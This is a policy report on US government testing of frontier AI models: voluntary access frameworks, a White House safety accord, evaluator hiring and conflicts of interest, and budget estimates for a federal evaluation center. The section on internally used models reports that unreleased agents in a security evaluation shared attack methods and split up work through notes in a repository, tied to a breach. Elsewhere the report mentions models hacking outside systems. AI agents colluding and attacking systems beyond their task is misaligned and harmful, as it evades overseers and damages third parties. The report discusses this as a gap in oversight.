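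Another clause rules out reading this part of the order as authority for a mandatory license, preclearance or permit. The clause is narrower than the ban on such requirements that Defense One describes, because agencies keep the powers Congress has given them by statute. The administration used one of those powers in the same month, when it placed export controls on two Anthropic models.

### An unpublished rulebook

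The order left the details to a voluntary framework, which officials showed to companies at the White House on August 4. The administration finalized it that month but had not published it as of September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that the companies could not scan or photograph the document and have largely had to rely on memory.

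People briefed on the meetings told Axios that the framework covers closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks (*Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). The framework doesn't define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", and the latter seems broader than the order's threshold, which concerns only hacking. One source told Axios that the definition amounts to the government telling companies, "you know what I mean". More than a month after the briefing, companies still did not know how to approach the government or who would review their models.

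Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Testing a nearly finished model gives the most relevant results, especially for safeguards, which developers often adjust late. But by then the company has probably set a launch date and has less time to fix a serious problem. The order would allow earlier contact, because a developer can ask about a model still under development.

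### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord sets out four layers of checks, some of them carried out by outside evaluators and the company's board. Companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend) and to give their oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking other systems. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that an independent board-level committee at each company reviews progress reports on these controls.

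Under the reported terms, the companies hire the evaluators, and government testers do not get access to any model. Trump called the accord "morally binding" but announced no way to enforce it. Two signers, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, described it as a start. Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done and said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Basu notes a vague reference to future "laws or regulations", which leaves room for a stricter system later.

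Officials from the White House's AI task force met the signers in early December and set a deadline for hiring an external auditor, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that this deadline is December 31 and that deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January.

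These dates show whether a company has hired an auditor, but not whether the auditor is competent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's firm sells AI assurance services, so it would gain from strict rules on who may do this work, but the question is fair. An auditor that depends on a developer for its fees has a reason to be lenient, and no federal body currently licenses auditors for the accord. Government testers could help by repeating a sample of an auditor's tests, but they would need access to the same models.

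### Models and agencies left out

A voluntary system misses any company that decides not to take part. The Congressional Research Service warned in July of gaps if major developers decline, if the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find risks. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports that secrecy has made this worse, because companies that missed the White House briefing may not volunteer for a process they know little about. The leading companies have also made different commitments. Microsoft has a CAISSI agreement but did not sign the accord. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but were not among the five companies in the 2024 and 2026 testing announcements.

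Models that a company uses only internally are a larger gap, because the review window depends on a planned release. A developer could use a powerful model for months before any review is due. The Hugging Face breach, which involved an unreleased OpenAI model, showed the danger. OpenAI's researchers traced it to early May. Nolan reports that agents struggling with security tasks in an evaluation began leaving each other notes in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a kind of message board where they shared partial methods of attack and divided up the work. A review shortly before launch would have come too late to catch this behavior.

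The August framework may slightly restrict internal use. Under the reported terms, "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the limit would last up to 30 days and apply only to models a company chose to submit.

The framework also excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run after release. Testers who wait for the release can get the weights without asking anyone, which in one sense makes these models the easiest to test. But they get the model at the same time as everyone else, and the developer cannot take it back if the testers find something alarming.

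Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and their developers have little reason to volunteer them for testing before release. Joseph Hoefer, of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for them (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). The administration has considered an order allowing US companies to host Chinese models only if the companies guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. It has also considered using the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would require a license for access. These measures could limit the use of Chinese models in the United States but would not give testers earlier access to them.

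American developers of open-weight models disagree about their exclusion from review. Avoiding a review could help them catch up with the leaders, but Nolan found that some worry about losing customers to closed models that look "government-approved", and do not know whether they could submit a model if they wanted to.

Some agencies can lack access to a model even when its developer cooperates, as CISA did for weeks after Claude Mythos Preview appeared. The June order directs CISA to help other agencies and operators of critical infrastructure get covered models "where appropriate", but does not guarantee CISA a copy of each model. The simplest fix would be for every access agreement to name the agencies that will receive the model or the results and set a date for each.

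Allied testers have had similar trouble. In September 2026, the White House wanted the US to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before UK AISI tested them, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. It dropped the request within weeks, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The request risked delaying a second opinion from one of the few governments able to give one.

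### Voluntary or compulsory access

Supporters of compulsory access argue that the public bears much of the risk while the developer decides whether anyone else may test the model. A company with an alarming model has the most to lose from an outside test, and competition gives it a reason to hurry. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Duball quotes Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, as arguing that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers will reduce the harm.

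CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, wants the government to have the power to block systems that pose an unacceptable national security risk. That goes further than compulsory access, because Congress could require a company to submit its model for testing and still let the company decide when to release it.

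One argument for voluntary access is that testers get better cooperation. They need the developer's help to set up a model, remove its safeguards and interpret strange results, and a company acting under compulsion may do only what the law demands. A law also has to specify the models and kinds of access in advance, although both change within months. Developers already supply versions with reduced safeguards, which the published term in the 2024 agreements does not mention. If the government had too few testers, compulsory review would also be slow and would delay the release of every model waiting for it. Trump told reporters that it is hard for outsiders to examine such complex models, which is true, but this is a better argument for hiring good testers than for relying on companies to check themselves.

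Developers are also under pressure to take part in the voluntary system. A source told Axios that it relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and the export controls on Anthropic gave every developer a reason to want that. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, calls the framework a "de facto licensing regime". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations makes the opposite objection, writing that the country cannot have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, Forlini reports. The administration could answer part of both complaints by publishing the rules, which would not require a new law or the release of any classified test.

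The largest developers cooperated in the summer of 2026, so a legal duty to provide access would probably add little to the testing of their public releases in the short term. It would add more for models used internally, and for a company that stopped cooperating after a test went badly. Congress could limit the duty to what those cases require. Developers would notify the government when a model reached a published capability level, even if they had no plans to release it, and would then give testers a listed set of access rights. The European Union already has legal powers over developers of the most powerful models. In the United States, such a duty would be worthwhile only if the agencies had enough skilled people to use the access.

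## Hiring, borrowing and contracting technical experts

Testing a frontier model takes several kinds of skill, and few people have them all, so an evaluation team needs a mix of specialists:

- Machine-learning engineers run the model. They connect it to its tools, write the agent software that lets it work for hours at a time, and look for the settings that bring out its best performance.
- Offensive-security specialists break into computer systems for a living, usually with the owner's permission. They build the networks that the model attacks and judge whether its methods would work on a real target.
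- Biologists and chemists write questions and laboratory tasks, and can tell a useful answer from one that only sounds right.
- Measurement scientists check that a test measures what it is supposed to, decide how many attempts it needs and calculate how uncertain the result is.
- Operations staff buy computing time, set up secure accounts, manage the paperwork with developers and get everyone else hired and paid.

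CAISI's teams are small, according to NIST, so one departure can leave a team with no expertise in a specialty such as virology.

The center does not have to employ every specialist itself. IFP expects the Energy and Homeland Security departments to help develop tests that need weapons expertise. It also expects most early staff to build tests, after which they could move on to running them. IFP thinks the tests could run for many years before needing major updates, which seems optimistic for hacking tests given how fast models improved in 2026. Still, the shift from building to running suggests using temporary staff for some of the building and permanent staff for the running.

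### Federal and industry pay

IFP's staffing plan assumed a salary of $195,200 for everyone at the center, which was the top of the general schedule (the main federal pay scale) in the Washington area in 2025. IFP says this overstates the pay of administrators and understates that of senior technical staff. A 1% raise brought the top of the scale to $197,200 for 2026.

New PhDs who join AI companies frequently receive total compensation of twice the federal cap, and senior researchers receive five times the cap or more, according to *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank. Using IFP's figure for the cap, that is about $390,000 for a new PhD and at least $976,000 for a senior researcher. Total compensation usually includes company shares, so the gap in cash pay is smaller, though shares in leading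 AI developers have been valuable.

Special pay authorities narrow the pay gap with industry only slightly. IFP wants to pay senior researchers above the cap through NIST's senior scientific posts or the excepted service, which covers federal jobs filled outside the usual competitive hiring process. A senior scientific post can pay at most about $228,000 in 2026, or 58% of the estimated pay for a new PhD in industry.

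Some people will accept lower pay for the sake of the work. FAS notes that many top industry researchers have sought university posts at drastically lower salaries for more research freedom. A government evaluator can offer early access to models from several rival companies, which no developer can match. According to Transformer, CAISI's head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead model alignment work at OpenAI. But researchers also like to publish, and in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments.

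### The main routes into government

The table compares the routes by pay, length of service, and rules on citizenship and conflicts of interest. "Federal ethics law" means the rules on government employees' shareholdings and former employers.

| Route | Top pay in 2026 | Length of service | Citizenship | Conflict rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil service post, ordinary or direct-hire | $197,200 | Usually permanent | Required at CAISSI | Federal ethics law |
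| Senior scientific post | About $228,000 | Usually permanent | Required at CAISSI | Federal ethics law |
| Critical-position pay, which needs special approval | About $253,000 | While the approval lasts | Required at CAISSI | Federal ethics law |
| US Tech Force | About $200,000 | Two years | Required | Federal ethics law |
| Loan from a university or nonprofit | The home employer's salary | Up to four years | Depends on the work | Federal ethics law |
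| Research fellowship at NIST | A fixed stipend | Usually two years | Required | NIST's rules for researchers |
| Contractor | No legal limit, though many contracts cap reimbursement at a figure above $600,000 | Length of the contract | Depends on the work | Terms of the contract |
| FFRDC | As for contractors | Agreements of up to five years, renewable | Depends on the work | The laboratory must be free of organizational conflicts |

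To fill an ordinary post, the agency writes a job description, advertises it, ranks the applicants, makes an offer and checks the person's background. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, took about 103 days on average to fill its mission-critical posts in fiscal 2024, according to a note Government Executive published with *House Democrats want answers on what CISA lost in workforce cuts* (DiMolfetta, 2026). CAISI may be faster or slower, but at GAO's pace, more than three 30-day review windows could pass between the start of hiring and the new evaluator's first day.

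Ordinary hiring also fails when nobody involved can judge the candidates. A personnel officer can confirm that an applicant has a computer science degree, but the best programmers may not have one, and only an engineer can tell whether an applicant can get a difficult model to work.

When qualified people are scarce, direct hire lets an agency fill jobs without ranking applicants or applying veterans' preference, the legal advantage former service members get in federal hiring. But it does not raise the salary or shorten the background check. Classified work also requires a security clearance, which can take much longer.

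### The US Tech Force

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, launched the US Tech Force in December 2025 to bring early-career technologists into agencies for two years. OPM reviews applications centrally and offers candidates to agencies, so agencies do not have to run their own searches.

The version of Executive Order 14409 that Trump signed had one new element, a required expansion of cybersecurity hiring, according to The Washington Times (2026). The Federal Register text does not mention people to test AI models. The recruiting that followed also concentrated on defense. On December 9, Curi (2026) reported in *The Trump administration is recruiting AI engineers to defend federal systems* that OPM is looking for engineers to find weaknesses in government systems and build AI-enabled protections for them. Some of these engineers could probably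 learn to test models, but their agencies will have plenty of other work for them.

The program has grown more slowly than planned. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reports that agencies had hired roughly 200 people by May, of whom only 10 had started work, and that about 60 had started by June and about 500 by mid-November. The goal for the first group is 1,000. The program has added about 90 people a month since June, and at that rate it would have about 630 by the end of the year. OPM insists it will reach its goal.

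The May figures suggest that choosing people was not the main delay. Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, said in June that bringing in a candidate takes a long time even after the Tech Force has found one. Pete Waterman, who runs the program that approves cloud services for federal use, wrote in August that veterans' preference had made hiring difficult. FedScoop reports that Waterman was temporarily placed on administrative leave over the post. That may discourage other managers from describing such problems in public.

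OPM is also setting up recruiting drives for particular departments. In July it launched War Force with the Defense Department to recruit hundreds of engineers with skills in AI, automation and data systems (Jamison, 2026, *OPM, DOW Launch War Force Recruiting Initiative*). The NSA, which is part of that department, could benefit, but CAISSI would be competing for some of the same people. Kupor, OPM's director, plans more such drives, and a small one for model evaluators would suit CAISSI better than a share of the general pool. It would need to recruit experienced people as well as beginners, because a team of recent graduates would have nobody to tell them when a test was badly built.

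### Temporary assignments and fellowships

Borrowing is often quicker because the person already has a job and a salary. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, an agency can borrow someone from a university, a state government, an FFRDC or certain nonprofits. Companies are not eligible, so a developer cannot lend an employee to CAISI this way. Agencies can also lend staff to each other, an arrangement called a detail. For example, the Energy Department could send CAISI a chemist for six months and keep paying their salary.

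These arrangements suit a specialist whom the center needs for one project. They work less well for the core team, because the lending agency can want the person back just when the center needs them most. If a new model alarms several agencies at once, for example, the Energy Department will also need the chemist it lent. IFP calls such loans piecemeal and says they would not be enough for even the smaller of its two versions of the center.

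CAISI's fellowship route is limited. Its Applied Systems team takes part in the NRC Research Associateship Program, which the National Academies run with application rounds in February and August. Someone who read NIST's careers page when it changed on September 30, 2026 would have had to wait until February to apply, and then longer for a decision. Fellowships bring in good researchers with time to work on testing methods, but they can't supply staff in time to test a model that arrives next week.

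The proposed EPIC Act would create a NIST Foundation, a nonprofit that could pay for larger fellowship programs with money from philanthropies and industry. FAS thinks a foundation could help run fellowships but would not provide sustained technical capacity on a large scale. If the foundation took industry money, it would also need a rule preventing fellows funded by an AI developer from testing that developer's models.

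### Contractors and the DualChem benchmark

A company under contract can pay its experts market salaries and assign them as soon as the contract starts. But awarding the contract can take months, especially if companies have to compete for it. The agency also has to specify the work in advance, even though a test of a new model often changes direction after the first results. When the contract ends, much of the practical knowledge leaves with the contractor.

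DualChem, the chemistry benchmark that Scale AI published in October 2026, shows how much an outside company can do. Scale and the center made it under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), which lets a federal laboratory contribute staff and facilities but not pay its partner. They had announced the partnership in February 2025, 20 months before DualChem, its first benchmark, appeared.

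According to FedScoop, Scale had the capacity to build evaluations, while the government knew more about the risks and chose chemistry as the first subject. Experts put together 600 questions on topics such as designing and making molecules, and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked the set. DualChem uses realistic questions whose answers could serve a good or a bad purpose, such as how to synthesize a protein, whereas earlier benchmarks used openly harmful requests.

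Scale then tested about 30 frontier models. A typical model answered about half of the 600 questions correctly, and the best answered about 400 (67%). The results on safeguards were more worrying. The models often rated the danger of a question differently from the experts, and even when a model identified a possible harmful use, it usually answered. The researchers had expected more refusals when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

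These findings are useful, and Scale is keeping the questions private. The researchers wanted to know how much a model helps a novice, but a correct answer to a written question does not show that a novice could follow it in a laboratory. Finding that out would take a trial comparing people who work with the model and people who work without it.

Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the company could easily repeat the exercise in any field the government cares about, and that the government should analyze the results and make the policy decisions. That is the right division of labor, but it works only if the government keeps its own chemists and measurement scientists. Without them, it cannot tell whether a result of 67% is alarming or whether the questions were good.

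Scale also has commercial ties to the companies whose models it tests. It builds evaluation tools for the private sector, and Meta bought a 49% nonvoting stake in Scale in June 2025, four months after the partnership with the center began. Nothing in the published results suggests that these ties affected DualChem. Still, CAISSI should not rely on Scale alone to judge models from Meta or its rivals.

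### The proposed National AI Laboratory

A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a private nonprofit laboratory that works for a government sponsor under limits on outside work. The best-known example is NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology runs. NASA sets broad goals for the laboratory, which has built and landed several Mars rovers. The laboratory's staff are not civil servants, so the General Schedule pay cap does not apply to them.

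The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) wants the Commerce Department to sponsor a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) for AI, called the National AI Laboratory. It would study how to measure models, look for security weaknesses, help write international standards and advise on export controls. It could start with a few dozen researchers and support staff, or grow toward the size of the Software Engineering Institute, a defense FFRDC with about 700 staff. FAS expects the freedom to publish and pursue long-term questions to attract researchers who would never join the civil service.

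Federal rules would require Commerce to show that no existing source can meet the need, that the government has enough expertise to judge the laboratory's work, and that support will be reasonably steady. The laboratory's operator would have to be autonomous, free of organizational conflicts of interest and open with its sponsor about its affairs. Commerce would also have to publish at least three notices over 90 days, and the White House budget office would review the plan.

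All this takes 12 to 18 months. Commerce published the first notice for its only existing FFRDC, which works on cybersecurity, in April 2013. It signed a contract 17 months later with MITRE, a nonprofit that runs several such laboratories. If Commerce published a first notice for the AI laboratory in January 2027, it could expect to open the laboratory between January and July 2028. Developers would probably release several generations of models in that time.

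The requirement that existing sources be inadequate is harder to meet than it looks. FAS argues that the cybersecurity FFRDC does not do general model evaluation and that the Software Engineering Institute concentrates on defense. Both points are fair for chemistry, biology and basic measurement research, but weaker for hacking, the only danger the June order covers. Commerce could ask its cybersecurity FFRDC to help with hacking tests now and see how well that works before creating another FFRDC.

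Under the proposal, the laboratory would also have the same conflict of interest as the Commerce Department, because it is supposed to help sell American AI abroad as well as find faults in it. A separate unit for security testing, with its own budget, would reduce the problem.

Older FFRDCs have had trouble with their sponsors too. FAS reports complaints that the Energy Department micromanaged its laboratories after it tightened oversight. Critics have also said that some agencies renew contracts without seriously considering alternatives, and that some laboratories drift beyond their original mission.

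The government would still need CAISSI if the laboratory were built. FAS relies on CAISSI to meet the rule that the government must be able to judge the laboratory's work. If the center lost its best people to the better-paid laboratory, Commerce would have nobody to check what it was buying. The proposal is a reasonable way to expand long-term research, but urgent tests of new models in 2027 will depend on people the government already has or can hire directly.

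### Turnover at CAISSI, NIST and CISA

Agencies have struggled to keep people as well as to hire them. Accounts differ on why Collin Burns lost the job of CAISI director in April 2026. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realizing he had worked for Anthropic. Transformer also links the decision to the administration's hostility toward the company. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a Commerce Department official thanked Burns for being willing to serve and said the department had decided to go in another direction. Sources said the department had picked Chris Fall while Burns was still completing the paperwork to start.

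Fall, by contrast, had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science, held several posts at the Office of Naval Research and spent three years as a vice president at MITRE (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). He resigned in July after three months, and a Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary. In October he joined the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, as a vice president (CSIS, 2026).

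Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting director. He had taken over NIST itself only on June 30. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but Raman was still doing both jobs in November.

The center may lose more of its leaders. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (October 12, 2026) relayed a report in The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center. A White House official cited poor coordination with Commerce and wanted the center's leaders closer to decisions about AI.

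That could give evaluators the influence they lacked in the spring, but it could also leave the people who run the tests without experienced managers. The plan makes more sense if the center can replace the three officials, and it was not recruiting that autumn. The center's careers page, which NIST updated on September 30, listed each of the six teams as "not hiring at this time" without giving a reason. The reason may have been a lack of money, the wait for a director or simply the end of the fiscal year that day.

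NIST as a whole lost staff in 2025, when the administration dismissed many recently hired federal workers and offered others paid resignation. CISA's losses were much larger. Nearly 1,000 people, about a third of its workforce, have been fired or quit since Trump took office, according to *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026). Industry leaders and local officials told a senator that the agency had become slower to respond. House Democrats asked GAO in August to find out what abilities the agency had lost.

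CISA has begun to rebuild. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, planned to hire about 300 people, and by September the agency was preparing to bring in roughly 250 (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). They were still waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). If all of them start, they will replace about a quarter of the people who left. Most will join operational teams and regional offices, which is a sensible priority for an agency that defends networks. But CISA also helps design the classified benchmark, so it needs at least a few people who understand model testing.

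The administration's 2027 budget request makes recruiting harder. Greig notes that it proposed eliminating nearly 900 more CISA positions. A candidate with an offer from a security company has good reason to ask whether the government job will still exist in a year.

### Hiring from developers

People who have worked at a frontier developer know things that are hard to learn elsewhere, such as which settings bring out a model's best performance, where a company's internal tests tend to be weak, and which technical excuses are plausible. If a developer says that removing a model's safeguards also made it less capable, someone who has trained such models can judge whether that is likely. This knowledge goes out of date within a year or two, so an agency needs to keep bringing in people who have recently worked at a developer.

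Experts who have worked for AI developers may own shares in a company they are supposed to test, have close friends there, hope to return or hold a grudge against it. A criminal statute bars federal employees from working on matters that directly affect their own financial interests. The exemption for small holdings in publicly traded companies does not cover shares in private ones. FAS points out that equity in private companies can complicate government employment for top researchers. A separate ethics rule generally bars new employees for a year from working on matters involving a former employer, unless their agency authorizes an exception.

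These rules can leave a small team short of staff. Suppose CAISSI had ten cyber evaluators, four of whom had left OpenAI within the past year. Without exceptions, only six could test a new OpenAI model. A damaging finding about OpenAI could help Anthropic, so if two of those six still owned Anthropic shares, they might also have to stand aside, leaving four people to do work planned for ten.

The best way to limit conflicts of interest is to recruit from several developers and from outside the industry, and to make new hires sell their shares before they start. Someone with no ties to the developer being evaluated should also sign off on each result. Contractors' employees can have the same conflicts, but the criminal conflict-of-interest statute does not cover them, so the contract has to include the safeguards.

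If the Post's account is right, the White House objected to Burns having worked at Anthropic, so selling shares or staying out of the company's tests would not have kept him in the job. His removal gave other Anthropic researchers a reason not to apply. A blanket objection to former employees of one developer is also a poor safeguard, because it does nothing about ties to other developers.

People also leave government for developers. Dean Ball, who helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policies, said in June 2026 that he was joining OpenAI to lead a team on AI policy and internal governance, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). Ball worked on policy, but an evaluator could make the same move. An evaluator who hopes for a job at a company may hesitate to embarrass it, and one who takes the job brings a good understanding of how the government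 tests models.

Federal law bars former government employees from representing a new employer before the government on specific matters they handled, but it does not generally stop them from taking the job. Congress could require evaluators to wait a year before joining a company whose models they had tested, but that would deter some applicants, who are already accepting half the pay. A shorter wait, during which the government kept paying the evaluators' salaries, would probably deter fewer applicants and would cost little because the group is so small.

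## Working out what an evaluation body costs

Staff are the largest cost of an evaluation body, so a budget starts with how many people each task needs. Suppose a center tests 12 models a year for dangers in hacking, biology and chemistry, for a total of 36 evaluations. If each evaluation takes four people six weeks, the testing takes 864 person-weeks a year. One person works about 44 weeks a year after leave, holidays and training, so the center needs about 20 evaluators. If another 15 people build new tests, 10 write standards and brief officials, and 7 handle management, purchasing and hiring, the center needs 52 staff in total.

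The next step is to multiply the headcount by each employee's all-in yearly cost, which includes salary, benefits and the organization's support costs. At $350,000 each, 52 people cost $18.2 million. Adding 10% for other overhead, another 10% of the new total for outside experts, and $100,000 of computing for each evaluation brings the budget to about $25.6 million.

Small changes in the assumptions change the estimate a lot. If each evaluation took nine weeks, the center would need about ten more evaluators and $4.2 million more. Busy months would also require more evaluators than the yearly average. If three of the 12 models arrived together, testing them all at once would take 36 evaluators.

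### What CAISSI has to spend

Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, which ended on September 30. The center also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to federal computer systems. The loan covered fiscal 2025 and 2026, so IFP counts half of it in each year and arrives at the often-quoted $15 million. The Associated Press, in a story on ABC News, counts only the yearly $10 million, which is why it puts the center's budget at about an eighth of its British counterpart's, while Transformer puts it at about a sixth.

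Both parts of the $15 million are somewhat uncertain. Under the agreement behind the 2026 spending law, which Federal Budget IQ quotes, NIST had to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, but the $10 million for the center was a maximum, so NIST could have spent less. The even split of the loan is also approximate. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* shows $4.3 million transferred from the agency that runs the fund in 2025 and none in 2026.

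With the loan period over, the center probably began fiscal 2027 with about a third less money than the year before. That would help explain why it was not hiring in the autumn. It may also have to repay the loan. According to the House Science Committee, Representative Lofgren offered an amendment to authorize "reimbursement of loans" during the June debate on H.R. 9363, the bill to write the center into law, but withdrew it.

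### The money proposed for 2027

Congress normally funds agencies in two steps. An authorization sets how much an agency may receive, and an appropriation provides the money. A center with a large authorization can therefore have nothing extra to spend if Congress doesn't appropriate the funds.

The administration asked for $27 million for CAISSI in fiscal 2027, an $11 million base plus a $16 million increase. About $11 million of the increase would go to rapid testing and $5 million to research and published evaluations. The increase would create 34 posts, but NIST expects only 25 person-years of work from them in the first year because filling them takes time.

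Pay and benefits make up $5.1 million of the increase, or about a third. The rest includes $3 million for research contracts, $2.1 million for other outside services and $1.8 million for equipment. The highest salary in the plan is $169,279, below the $195,200 that IFP assumes. Paying IFP's figure to everyone except the three administrative support staff would add about $1.8 million a year with benefits. If NIST cannot fill the senior posts, higher pay would probably be a better use of money than another contract.

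NIST expects the increase to raise the number of reports the center publishes on frontier models from four to eight in 2027 and from five to twelve in 2029. This number is a poor measure of the center's work, most of which never becomes a public report. The administration also decided in June to stop the center from publishing its assessments, and as long as that decision stands, the center could test every major model and still miss its target.

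H.R. 9363 would authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 through 2032, less than the administration requested. Transformer attributes the figure to a House rule that keeps such bills within a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. Representative Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called the amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, the amount in his draft Great American AI Act. He withdrew the amendment. According to Roll Call, he said it was not yet possible to know exactly how much money the center needs. Committee chairman Brian Babin also supports a higher figure.

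Congress has not yet decided the appropriation for 2027. The House spending bill, which reached the full chamber as the House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 8845* (2026), provides $725 million for NIST's research, excluding local projects. That is $119 million less than in 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. The Senate's draft came out on November 12, after what McKenzie's *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (2026) calls a long delay. It provides $1.1 billion for all of NIST, including work outside the research account, so the House and Senate figures are not directly comparable. The summary in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* gives no separate amount for CAISSI.

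Congress has not yet agreed on a bill, so agencies are running on a temporary funding law that expires on December 11, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Such laws usually hold spending at the previous year's rate. At that rate, CAISSI would get about $2 million from October 1 to December 11, and no money for the 34 new posts.

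### The Institute for Progress model

IFP based its estimate on the tasks in the administration's AI Action Plan. It priced a "limited" center at $26 million a year and an "equipped" one at $84 million. The limited center would run basic tests on new American and foreign models and write baseline standards. The equipped center would run more tests more often, carry out all the plan's tasks, and help set up a network through which banks and utilities warn each other about AI attacks.

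The model uses an all-in personnel cost of about $350,000 per employee, which is 1.8 times the assumed salary. It adds 10% for other overhead, then adds 10% of that subtotal for contracts and grants and another 8% of it for computing. The total is about 1.3 times the personnel cost (1.1 × 1.18), or about $454,000 per employee.

The table below shows the costs and head counts for the equipped center. The total and the costs in the first four rows come from IFP. The other amounts and all the head counts are calculated from IFP's rates, assuming those four costs cover only personnel, so they may differ slightly from IFP's own spreadsheet.

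| Item | Yearly cost | People |
|---|---|---|
| Bring AI experts into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Develop evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Follow AI progress and run evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Share findings and work with industry and foreign standards bodies | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Leadership, operations and other support | $12.7 million | 36 |
| Other overhead | $6.5 million | |
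| Contracts and grants | $7.1 million | |
| Computing | $5.7 million | |
| Total | $84 million | About 185 |

The support row looks high. It works out to one support person for every four people on the main tasks, whereas IFP describes one for every six to ten. With IFP's ratios, the total would be $74–79 million. IFP writes "up to" $84 million, so that figure is best read as an upper estimate for this list of tasks.

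IFP's all-in cost of $454,000 per post could be too high or too low. IFP took its multiplier from NIST's accounts, where it already covers the institute's internal operating costs, so the extra 10% may count some overhead twice. But the flat salary is too low for the most experienced researchers. NIST's own request implies a similar figure, as its $16 million increase divided by 34 posts comes to about $472,000 each.

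The same rates show roughly what the other proposals would buy:

| Yearly budget | Where the figure comes from | People | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 2026 appropriation | 22 | $0.7 million |
| $15 million | 2026 appropriation plus half the loan | 33 | $1.0 million |
| $20 million | H.R. 9363 | 44 | $1.4 million |
| $26 million | IFP's limited center | 57 | $1.8 million |
| $27 million | Administration's 2027 request | 59 | $1.8 million |
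| $84 million | IFP's equipped center | 185 | $5.7 million |
| $100 million | Great American AI Act draft | 220 | $6.8 million |

IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to AI evaluation as the United Kingdom does. That comparison is weak, because a larger government does not have more frontier models to test.

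### Computing for long tasks

The least convincing part of the IFP model is the 8% for computing. It ties the computing budget to the number of employees, but the cost depends on how long the tests run.

Suppose one attempt at a very hard task, such as finding an unknown weakness in an encryption method, costs $100,000 in model usage. The equipped center's annual computing budget of $5.7 million would pay for 57 attempts, and the limited center's $1.8 million for about 18. Giving each of 12 models five attempts at each of two such problems would cost $12 million, more than twice the equipped center's computing budget.

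Most tests are far cheaper. If an attempt at a small hacking task cost $20, ten attempts at each of 40 tasks would cost $8,000. Either of IFP's centers could afford thousands of these tests, but a dangerous new ability is most likely to show up first in the long tasks. A separate computing budget, with its own allowance for long tasks, would be safer than one set as a percentage of staff costs.

Developers could also give government testers free use of their models. This would cut the center's costs, but a developer could then limit the testing by limiting the free usage. The center should have enough money to continue a test after the free usage runs out.

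### The Federation of American Scientists' estimate

A larger estimate comes from *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a Federation of American Scientists memo that proposes an expanded CAISI. The center would cost an estimated $67–155 million a year to run, plus $155–275 million to set up.

Most of the yearly cost is for staff, who would be about as numerous as those at IFP's equipped center. The memo calls for 80–150 technical staff. If they made up 70% of employees, about the middle of the memo's staffing breakdown, the whole center would have about 114–214 people. At IFP's rates, they would cost $52–97 million a year. The rest of the difference probably comes from running a secure facility and from extra duties. The center's director would be the president's principal adviser on AI risks, and a separate division would handle emergencies.

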